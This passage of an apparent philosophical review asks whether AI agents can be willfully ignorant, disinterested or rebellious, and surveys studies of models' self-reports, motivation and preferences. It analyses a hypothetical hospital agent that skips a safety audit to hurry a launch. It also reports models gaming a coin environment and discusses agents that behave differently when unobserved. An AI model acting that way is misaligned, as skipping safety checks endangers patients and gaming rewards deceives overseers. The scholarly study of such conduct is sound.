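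On a standard account, people who introduce a name intend it to refer to something. When a language model introduces a name, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the relevant intention might be a human's. It might belong to the person who wrote the prompt, but a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. The reader's interpretation is a more promising candidate, but it would also seem to give linguistic meaning to a frog's croak that happened to sound like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather. There is no such puzzle if the model itself has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

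Showing that a model is capable of novel reference would not come close to showing that it can have an attitude such as willful ignorance. Millière and Buckner report Pepp's suggestion that novel reference may need only a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, without full beliefs and intentions. Even a model that intends a name to refer to Robespierre may be unable to wish not to learn something. At most, the argument removes one reason for thinking that the hospital's agent could not have a motive, which is that all its words are borrowed.

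Critics have long complained that interpretationism attributes attitudes too easily, since Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat as a very simple believer. Lederman and Mahowald answer with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Someone who talked to it for an hour might be sure it had beliefs, but would be wrong, because treating it as a table of stock responses predicts its mistakes better. Nobody has an equally manageable way to predict a modern model's output without attributing beliefs to it. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model's output will be that Lu probably teaches, does research and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what it was told about Lu. Lederman and Mahowald accept that spiders and fish may have beliefs too, but deny that having beliefs implies much intelligence.

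Ned Block's imaginary machine from 1981 is a tougher case. It holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a vast database of possible exchanges. Its behaviour is as predictable from the intentional stance as a person's, yet it does not seem to think. Language models work differently, since they can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that is absent from their training data. But the example suggests that intelligent behaviour may not be enough for belief, and that how the system produces it also matters. An interpretationist can reply that the machine is physically impossible, and that intuitions about impossible machines are a poor guide to what beliefs are.

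### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalism is closely related to interpretationism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which an agent believes something if it is disposed to behave as though it were true. Eric Schwitzgebel developed a richer version in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). He holds that each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions to act, speak, infer and feel that people associate with it, and that someone has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough. An engineer who believes that the triage program is faulty will say so in confidence, expect complaints after the launch, and feel uneasy as the deadline approaches.

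The hospital's agent could have the dispositions to speak, act and infer like this engineer, though whether it could feel uneasy is a separate question. Schwitzgebel's account sets no exact number of dispositions that a believer must have, and he thinks that many human cases are indeterminate too. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a white professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when other students do. Schwitzgebel would describe which dispositions she has, without saying either that she believes in equality or that she does not.

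Something similar may be true of the models that cited the probability of a fault in their justifications, even though changing that probability had little effect on what they did. They were disposed to talk as if the risk was important, but only weakly disposed to act as if it was. A dispositionalist need not say either that such a model believed the risk was serious or that it did not. Willful ignorance requires a suspicion, so an agent that matches only part of the stereotype of suspecting may be willfully ignorant only to a degree, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide.

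Unstable dispositions are a bigger problem than partial ones. Small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session may create a separate agent, so a model that plays chess in one conversation and writes poetry in another would be two agents, one that wants to win and one with no interest in chess. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce different behaviour in different circumstances, and what the model says may be a poor guide to what it believes.

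The two replies have different implications for the unread audit. An agent that lasts for one session could be willfully ignorant, because avoidance like Speer's can happen entirely within a single episode. It could hardly have a rebellious character, which must show across varied situations. If the stable goal is to please the user, the agent may have skipped the audit because it guessed that the hospital wanted a quick launch. It would then have a desire to satisfy the hospital but no aversion to the truth.

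One objection to dispositionalism is that a sufficiently good actor could have all the outward dispositions of a believer without the belief. The usual reply is that the actor is disposed to behave differently once the audience has gone. For the hospital's agent, this means also considering how it behaves when no prompt mentions safety and nothing suggests a test. The reply is less convincing for an agent that never drops the pretence, and anyone troubled by that possibility will want to know what is going on inside the agent.

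### Representationalism

According to representationalism, a belief or desire requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. Jerry Fodor, one of the view's best-known defenders, thought that these states are sentences in an inner language. For the hospital's agent to suspect a fault, an internal state would have to represent the fault and influence the agent's behavior as suspicions do, for example by making it less confident about the launch.

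Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two and begin with internal representation, for which they take five conditions from existing theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in reasoning that follows familiar human patterns. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and a selection process, such as evolution or training, should have produced it. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. Their main example is the Othello network, whose internal representation of the board researchers could read with an error rate of 1.7%. When the training games included only three of Othello's four possible opening moves, the network did equally well in games that began with the fourth, which it could not have done by remembering games.

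This evidence is limited, because Millière and Buckner point to later work suggesting that the Othello network relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent representation of the board. They also discuss the worry that training on text selects for states that track words rather than the world. One response is that post-training often rewards factual accuracy, which would select for states that track facts. Goldstein and Levinstein's first conclusion, that models have robust internal representations, is therefore plausible but disputed. It also covers much simpler contents than "this audit would force me to delay the launch".

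They leave open whether models also have robust dispositions to act. One piece of evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early ChatGPT model made higher offers as the proposer after first playing the responder, while GPT-4's offers did not change. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they break a large task into parts, write and test code, and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a test failed and wants to fix the problem.

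Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agent's goals, that current agents begin each session with no memory of the last, and that post-training seems to produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two points are weaker, since employees also get many of their goals from other people, and a person with severe amnesia can still want a glass of water. The third is stronger, because an agent with a desire should pursue the same end by different means as circumstances change, and competing tendencies may not serve any end consistently.

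Engineers can also supply the missing memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents that store their observations and aims as English sentences in text files and consult them when deciding what to do. It argues that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, with English as their language of thought. If the hospital's agent kept a file containing the line "audit probably shows a fault, launch without opening it", that would be unusually direct evidence of a representation. To be a motive, the line would also have to guide the agent's behaviour. If an engineer deleted it and the agent skipped the audit anyway, the line would not be the motive. *AI Wellbeing* acknowledges that some functionalists, who think a mental state must have the role that psychology discovers in humans, may not accept that such agents have beliefs.

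Another objection is that language models may not be able to learn in the way belief requires. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence, but a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does adapt to what it reads within a session. The hospital agent's suspicion would then begin when the failed test in the deployment log enters the text the agent is working from. If the harness later removes the log from that text and no note of it remains, the suspicion disappears, and skipping the audit after that would not be willful ignorance.

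Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists will find the question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But access alone does not tell researchers which state is the suspicion, and probes meant to find what a model takes to be true have failed on simple negated sentences. Willful ignorance would be even harder to find. It would require one state that represents the likely fault and another that represents learning about it as something to avoid, and the two would have to produce the omission together.

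### Consciousness and intrinsic intentionality

John Searle would have considered the search for attitudes in language models hopeless. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and receive excellent answers, but the man understands neither. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, making him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics responded that the man might then contain a second system that understands Chinese even though he does not.

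Intentionality is the property of being about something. Searle distinguished intrinsic from derived intentionality, and Keshet (2026) illustrates the difference in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* with a person who sees a dog in a yard and a thermometer that displays 22°C. The person's thought means something to the person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. The thermometer's display is about temperature only because people read it that way, and a thermometer with a wrong reading is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet places language models with the thermometer, partly on the grounds that their training on text relates words only to other words.

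Keshet's main conclusion is about responsibility. He argues that to be responsible for an action, an agent must be able to commit itself to the action, regard it as its own and answer for it, and that this requires intrinsic intentionality. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure then picks one. The same prompt may therefore produce INSPECT on one run and SKIP on the next. Keshet says this variation is randomness, not choice. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because the selection still depends on statistics or an external score. On this view, the hospital's agent neither suspected anything nor decided to leave the audit closed.

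Keshet is right that randomness does not create choice, but a model might still make choices through whatever process sets the probabilities before sampling. Sampling explains why two runs with the same prompt can differ, but not why o3's inspection rate in Tafveez's experiment rose sharply with the severity of the possible problem. An operator can also switch off the randomness, so that the model always produces its most probable token, without removing whatever process makes one option more probable. Keshet's argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about intrinsic intentionality.

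Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next token in human text, without sampling. This is accurate for the first stage, but in reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model generates its own answers and developers reward the better ones. Millière and Buckner warn more generally against inferring from a system's initial training on word prediction that it only predicts words. Describing a system's capacities fully requires examining what training produced.

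Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a text-only model has an indirect causal connection with the world, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the model's internal states. A representation also does not always need to be caused by what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because falling air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. Many models now also process images. Keshet responds that such models often rely on patterns in text instead of the image. But models can do this to varying degrees, whereas intrinsic and derived meaning are supposed to differ in kind.

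Keshet considers the intentional stance as an objection to his view. He answers that the stance helps us predict a system but cannot show that the system's beliefs mean anything to it. Dennett would deny that there is any such further fact. Neither can refute the other by citing the hospital agent's behaviour, because they disagree about whether any behaviour, however complex, could be enough.

Functionalists offer a different objection, since they identify a mental state by its causal role rather than the material that realises it. Keshet replies that equivalence between inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful for it. This is a good reply to people who think matching behaviour is sufficient, but most functionalists also care about internal organisation. They could deny that Block's database machine thinks but accept that a model with the right internal processes does.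 Keshet needs a reason why no such organisation could make a state meaningful to the system, and his examples of thermometers, which have almost no organisation, don't provide one.

Searle, as Shevlin notes, went further and made consciousness a condition of genuine intentionality. If he was right, the case against the hospital's agent having such attitudes is currently strong, because Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus that today's language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on living tissue, while others think that models lack features engineers could add, such as the right feedback loops. But psychologists regularly explain human behaviour by unconscious attitudes and motives, and a person's avoidance of bad news may be barely conscious. So showing that a model feels nothing would not be enough to show that it cannot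 want anything.

### From pursuing a goal to endorsing a motive

AI researchers and philosophers do not always mean the same thing by "agent". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, observes that in AI research the word often implies neither subjectivity nor robust moral responsibility. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes a narrower use, defining an agent as something that things can be "up to". Willful ignorance, disinterest and rebelliousness require different degrees of agency, so it helps to order the accounts from least to most demanding.

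Minimal agency is the least demanding kind. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a version in which an agent is distinct from its environment, can initiate interactions with it, and has goals that guide its behaviour. A bacterium that swims towards sugar plausibly qualifies. Some philosophers deny that AI systems reach even this level. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems work within pre-programmed objectives and have no true goal-directed behaviour. But the bacterium did not choose its goal either, and whether a system pursues a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from.

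Patrick Butlin's account, which Millière and Buckner summarise, defines an agent as a system that can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably do this. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most current systems fall short because designers specify their goals. The hospital's system could therefore count as an agent that pursues a successful launch without yet desiring one.

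A system that has beliefs and desires might also act on them with some control over the result. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action, and has intentional states that make the difference to what it does. He starts from Dennett's intentional stance but interprets it so that agency depends less on the observer. He does not require unpredictability, so it doesn't matter whether the operator switches off random sampling. The hospital's agent had an alternative if it could have opened the file. It had control only if its beliefs and desires made the difference, so that an otherwise similar agent with a stronger concern for patients would have opened it. List does not claim that any current system meets these criteria.

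Acting for reasons requires still more. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call an agent weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) adopts this standard and suggests that current language models arguably show some of this responsiveness. The difference in o3's inspection rates between negligible and severe problems fits that suggestion. Keshet would answer that a model responds to patterns in the text and does not recognise reasons as reasons. It would help to test whether a model responds to the danger itself or only to alarming words, but no behavioural result would satisfy someone who thinks that recognising a reason requires intrinsic intentionality.

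The most demanding capacity is having second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, which Harry Frankfurt described in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it follows its strongest desire without caring which desire that is, and he thought that animals and small children are wantons. A model can easily write that it wishes it were more careful, but it would have a second-order desire only if this wish tended to change which of its motives it acted on.

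*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes a profile of agency with several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can rank high on one and low on another, so treating these capacities as a ladder is a simplification. The hospital's agent has more impact on the world than a chatbot with the same underlying model because it has access to the deployment system, but it may be no better at acting for reasons.

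An agent can be disinterested only if it cares about something, so it needs desires that last and continue to guide its conduct. It does not need to reflect on its motives, since a cat can be uninterested in a toy without having any view about its own. If Butlin is right about desires, an agent whose only goal is whatever the current prompt specifies is not yet capable of disinterest, however little it does for patients.

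To be willfully ignorant, an agent must have beliefs about its own knowledge, since it must be aware that there is something it has not found out. It must also be able to respond to reasons, because it makes little sense to say that it ought to have looked if no reason could have moved it to look. It does not have to endorse its motive, since Speer, for example, could have avoided the truth while being ashamed of doing so.

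Rebelliousness also requires responding to reasons, since a rebel has to recognise that an order is supposed to be a reason to act before rejecting it as one. A principled rebel also needs Frankfurt's higher capacity, because they endorse their own resistance. List discusses Martin Luther, who is said to have told his judges that he could do no other when they asked him to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett took this to show that a free choice does not need alternatives. List replies that Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values. This reading also makes better sense of Luther as a rebel, because defiance is impressive only in somebody who could have obeyed.

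### Whether the agent ought to have looked

According to Lynch's analysis, an agent is willfully ignorant only if it should know the truth, or arguably should. "Should" does not always imply blame. A hospital can say that a smoke alarm should have sounded without blaming the alarm. Keshet calls this thin normativity, meaning that one can judge an output correct or incorrect, and he allows that it applies to language models. But calling someone willfully ignorant usually also implies that they can be at fault.

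Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) that some AI systems can be at fault in the specific sense that philosophers call attributability. If somebody steps on your foot to hurt you, her action reveals that she is cruel, and disapproval is fitting, whereas it reveals nothing bad about her if a third person pushed her. Being at fault in this sense does not imply that she deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

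Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane he finds a man lying in the road, sees that stopping would delay him and that nobody is watching, and drives over him. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same. Travis is blameworthy because he does not care about the man's life. Altehenger and colleagues say the same is true of Tesber, if not caring about something means lacking an intrinsic desire for it, that is, not wanting it for its own sake.

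They then check whether a machine could have intrinsic desires under four theories of desire. If desires are dispositions to do whatever one expects to bring about a certain result, Tesber qualifies. It also qualifies if desires are states whose function is to cause such behaviour, provided that design or learning can give a state that function. On the reward theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that tends to strengthen recent behaviour when it registers that thing, and many machines learn in this way. Tesber's case is doubtful only on the theory that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure, and they think that question is open.

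The reward theory fits a deployed language model less well than it fits Tesber. Developers normally compute the rewards during training, often with a separate program, and the weights stay fixed while the model works for the hospital. On a strict reading, the deployed model has no active reward system and so no intrinsic desires, although the theory might still apply to the larger system that trained it. The theory that identifies desires with dispositions does not have this problem.

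Even if Tesber lacks a desire to avoid killing, that lack must also explain what it did. An absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing was a realistic possibility. A lack of rain can therefore explain why crops failed, but the fact that aliens did not bring eternal life to all creatures on Earth cannot, even though the crops would have survived if they had. Altehenger and colleagues argue that a desire to avoid killing was a realistic possibility for Tesber because its designers could have given it one. On the same grounds, they do not blame dogs and toddlers, who could not easily have acquired such a desire. The hospital's agent would meet this condition if its developers could have trained it to care about patients and it would then have opened the audit.

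Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot is not responsible for what it does because engineers choose its goals, which makes it like a person whom somebody has manipulated into having bad values. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if neuroscientists had made him so, though it might then be unfair to punish him. Their reply is persuasive for attributability, which concerns what an agent is like and not how it became that way.

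Keshet disagrees with Altehenger and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Keshet denies that models are responsible in the sense that requires an agent to be able to justify or repudiate its actions, and Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that AI systems can do this. They also say that blaming Tesber is compatible with blaming its designers or users, so their view need not excuse developers. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a machine's desires are its own. Keshet would say that Tesber's goal of maximising profit has meaning only for the people who built it. Altehenger and colleagues mention Searle's arguments against machine intentionality but set them aside, calling them controversial and unconvincing.

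Tesber is also an invented case, in which profit is by stipulation the only intrinsic desire. Nobody has a comparable list of the intrinsic desires of the hospital's agent. Even with such a list, the argument about Tesber would fit disinterest better than willful ignorance, because Tesber knows that the man is there and does not care. To blame the agent for willful ignorance, one would have to show that it avoided the audit in order to stay ignorant, and that this revealed something bad about what it wanted. On Keshet's view, the duty to read the audit always belonged to the people who deployed the agent.

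### The positions side by side

Shevlin distinguishes three frameworks for thinking about minds in AI. In the first, language models are mindless machines, and ascribing mental states to them is false and inappropriate. In the second, such ascriptions are false but useful, as with fictional characters. In the third, which he develops most sympathetically, models may be minimal cognitive agents with limited beliefs and desires that come in degrees. He thinks "it is just a statistical algorithm" is too quick an argument for the first framework, because correctly describing a mechanism does not by itself make a psychological explanation redundant.

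He also separates shallow mental concepts, which apply to a system largely regardless of how it is built inside, from deep ones, which depend on its internal construction. He counts belief and desire as shallow. If he is right, a machine very unlike a human could have the suspicion and aversion involved in willful ignorance. Caring may be a deeper concept, particularly if Haugeland is right that it requires having something at stake in one's own life. Disinterest would then be harder for a model to have than willful ignorance. Rebelliousness could be shallow if it is only a disposition to reject orders because of who gives them, and deep if it includes resentment.

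The table applies each position to the claim that the hospital's agent left the audit unread because it did not want to know about a fault.

| Position | Nearest of Shevlin's frameworks | Could the claim be literally true? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Lederman and Mahowald) | Minimal cognitive agents | Yes, if it predicts the agent's conduct better than its rivals do | A simpler explanation that predicts equally well, such as saving points |
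| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Minimal cognitive agents | Yes, perhaps only to a degree | Avoidance that vanishes when the prompt is slightly reworded |
| Representationalism (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Minimal cognitive agents, if internal states guide action stably | Possibly, but their evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive | No internal state for the suspicion, or one that plays no part in the omission |
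| Intrinsic intentionality (Searle, Keshet) | Mindless machines | No | Nothing in its conduct could count in favour, so no test of conduct is needed |

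## What models report about their own motives and character

Researchers could ask the hospital's agent whether it is bored by audits or resents orders. Psychologists routinely use questionnaires to ask people about such attitudes, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. A model's answers are evidence of an attitude only if they are connected with what the model does or with what goes on inside it.

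### Questionnaires made for people

The Big Five Inventory is the personality questionnaire researchers most often use on models. Respondents rate how far they agree with short statements about themselves, and their answers add up to scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To test a model, researchers paste a statement and the answer scale into a prompt and ask for a number. Since the number can change with the prompt and with random sampling, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, collected 27 answers to each item from each model, varying the standing instructions and the amount of randomness. Researchers also need to rewrite or remove some items. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, dropped statements such as "I sweat when anxious".

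A questionnaire is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated under conditions that should make no difference. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and a common check is whether the scores predict relevant behaviour. Suppose three agents rate their own thoroughness at 6, 4 and 2 out of 7, and give the same ratings a week later. The reports are perfectly reliable. But if the agents that answered 6 and 2 each open half of their audits, while the one that answered 4 opens nine in ten, the correlation between report and behaviour is zero. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that higher scores on one measure do not go with higher or lower scores on the other.)

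### Ratings of motivation

The most favourable evidence comes from *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models to rate their motivation to do each of 1,305 tasks on a scale of 0 to 100. The tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral.

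The models' task ratings covered the whole scale, although a model trained to be helpful might have rated every task highly. Programming tended to score high and repetitive work low, and task category accounted for 68% of the variance in ratings. When the researchers asked again, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.88 on average. The models also gave reasons, and one called counting to a billion repetitive and time-consuming.

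Nahum and colleagues then had the models break their motivation down into interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. The first three tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers called them "want". Mastery and a lack of fear formed another group, "able". The distinction could help separate inability from unwillingness, but the two groups correlated at 0.66, so it is hard to tell from a low overall rating whether a model is unable or unwilling.

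In separate sessions, the models attempted the tasks and GPT-4o graded the results. Correlations between motivation ratings and overall grades ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, similar to what psychologists find in people. The 0.41 comes from ratings the models gave after the attempt, when they could see their own answer, so they may partly have been judging the answer.

Task difficulty could explain much of the rest. The collection included 169 physical tasks a language model cannot perform, 70 requests it should refuse, and 83 repetitive or exhaustive tasks. The researchers also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, which is not enough to count to a billion. A model that gave impossible tasks low ratings and then failed at them would produce a positive correlation even if its ratings reflected only what it could do. Comparing ratings with effort on tasks the model can easily finish would be more informative.

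The choice experiment is less open to this objection about grades. The researchers showed each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and do it, but stopped the output once it had chosen. The ratings came from other sessions, so a model could not match its choice to a number it had just written. All five models were more likely to choose a task the higher they had rated it relative to the other. When a model chose the same task on both of two attempts, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The connection is loose, however. The models chose the higher-rated task only about 58% of the time, though tied ratings may have lowered that figure.

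Discouragement had a larger effect. Before some tasks, the researchers told the model that the task was probably too difficult and that its effort would make no real difference. The models then reported much lower motivation. In the choice experiment, they picked the discouraged task in 12.5% of pairs, compared with 50% when neither task had such a warning. When they had to do a discouraged task, they wrote less, and GPT-4o gave their work lower grades for effort and overall quality.

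This looks like discouragement, but a cooperative model might do the same. The warning gives it reason to think the task is infeasible and ends with "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by letting the model fail at several similar tasks, without commenting on effort, and then giving it one it can do.

Encouragement reliably raised motivation ratings, but its effects on effort and quality differed between models. One prompt promised the model $1,000. The model had no obvious way to spend it, but the promise still raised its reported motivation, which suggests that the model had learned how people respond to money.

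The models could have learned much of this pattern from text about people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks. Some participants rated how motivated a typical person would be, and others rated a typical AI system. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for people and at 0.39 with those for AI. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of people but not of AI.

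A model trained on many complaints about tedious work can give counting a low rating, repeat that rating the next day, and choose to plan a holiday instead of counting, all without detecting a state of its own. People also learn from others how to talk about motivation, so the origin of the words does not make a model's reports false. A model's rating adds information about the model only if it predicts the model's choices better than a stranger could by knowing which jobs people generally find dull.

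Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they have motivation, and leave open whether it exists as an internal state. The models were old when the study appeared in March 2026, and none was designed to reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the models that now work as agents.

### Where reports and behaviour come apart

Questionnaires about general character have been worse at predicting behaviour. Han and colleagues compared the self-reported traits of 12 post-trained models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. To test sycophancy, they gave a model a moral dilemma, presented it again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model switched sides. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people,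 compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, at 82%.

The self-descriptions were nonetheless quite stable. Researchers compared six models before and after post-training and found that the training reduced the variability of Big Five scores by 40%. When they told models to adopt an agreeable persona, self-reported agreeableness rose steeply, but the models' tendency to give in to the user changed little and inconsistently.

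The Big Five may be a poor choice of test, because broad traits predict single acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, addressed this objection by asking 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, reports and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks, which is about as strong as the correlation in people.

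The researchers then asked the questions in a separate conversation. The correlation between reports and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, which they measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' reports about sycophancy remained fairly consistent between the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour did not, with a correlation of −0.02. Like those of the three imaginary agents, the reports were stable but did not predict behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier answers had influenced their behaviour while those answers were still in the prompt.

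If the hospital's agent writes "I always read safety reports" and then opens the audit, it may have opened the audit because it had just written that sentence. To learn about a lasting disposition, the hospital would need to ask the question in one session and observe the launch in another. When the researchers used separate sessions, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relationship between their answers and their behavior across the tasks.

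A report can also be informative without being true. On a test of implicit bias, stronger reported intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. The correlation between reported intention and avoiding stereotypes was −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. Someone who knew this could predict the behaviour from the reports, but only by expecting the opposite of the stated intention.

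Studies of values find similar gaps, although the "actions" they measure are often only text. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as equality or social power, across combinations of 12 countries and 11 topics. Separately, the models chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Agreement between the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures overstate the gap because the score ignores cases where a model endorsed a value and chose the matching action. GPT-4o-mini contradicted its stated view in about 15% of cases.

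People, like models, don't always choose in line with the values they profess. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave a standard values questionnaire to ten models and 47 people, then had them choose what to do in dilemmas taken from Reddit. Stated values correlated with choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks values, but it is a good reason not to rely on the questionnaire alone.

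The same researchers use the term "role-play resistance" for the fall in accuracy when models had to answer as a person who held a given value, instead of just picking the option that best fitted it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fall averaged 3.9%. This could happen without any unwillingness to play the role, because an imagined person who prizes achievement may also care about their family, and a model that takes this into account will sometimes pick a different option.

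Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire items into dilemmas that a user might bring to an assistant, and tested what 25 models advised. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive choices. One of the traits, assertiveness, included challenging authority, which is close to what a questionnaire about rebelliousness would cover. However, a model that advises a user to stand up to a manager is not itself defying anyone, so even an accurate forecast of its advice would be weak evidence of whether it follows orders.

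Better questionnaires may help, but writing them for language models has not been enough so far. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which the gap between self-report and behavior remained even with such a questionnaire. Asking about a specific task has given more promising results, so a model's rating of a particular audit is a better guide to its behavior than its description of itself as conscientious.

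### Stated interests in a virtual environment

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did when they could move around. Tagliabue and Dung first asked each model repeatedly what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 named AI and creativity more often.

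The researchers then built a text environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could enter a room, read and answer letters, or wait. Each model had ten sessions of free exploration. In ten more sessions, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the critical room cost 2. In another ten, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical room.

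For each model, the table shows the share of letters it read that came from its favourite room. In free exploration, this share would be about 25% for a model with no preference.

| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | fell, as the model turned to the critical room |

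Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 stated interests that matched the free choices they made in separate sessions. This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the models could have departed from their stated interests in several ways. However, a trained habit of steering conversations towards consciousness could also explain the match, since it would affect both what the models said and what they chose.

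The results involving coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that continuing to choose a room at ten times the price suggests a strong preference. But the coins bought nothing except entry, and nobody had given the models a reason to save them. Opus 4 also misjudged its balance, and sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left. Some models discovered they could collect coins by walking in and out of rooms without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its time doing this when the critical room paid most.

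These sessions also produced remarks that a reader could easily take for boredom or inner conflict. Sonnet 4 sometimes called material "a waste of time". In one session with rewards, Opus 4 wrote that it had to resist the temptation to collect coins, and it did stop visiting rooms almost entirely. But the models showed little sign of particularly disliking repetition. In free exploration, Opus 4 was drawn to its favourite topics, but it read an average of 2.1 letters from the room of repetitive tasks, about the same as the 2.0 it read from each of the rooms of coding problems and criticism.

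In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave these models and an open model, Hermes 3, a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, and varied the prompt in small ways that should not have mattered. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a block of computer code raised its average score from 178 to 204, on a scale from 42 to 294. Reading an unrelated dialogue first raised Sonnet 3.7's score from 210 to 253. Within each version of the prompt, however, a model's answers were mostly consistent with one another, even though it answered every item in a fresh session. The researchers compare this to nudging a radio dial and landing on another complete station. They suggest that the changes may shift the model along internal directions associated with different personas. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has a stable underlying condition.

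### Whether models can introspect

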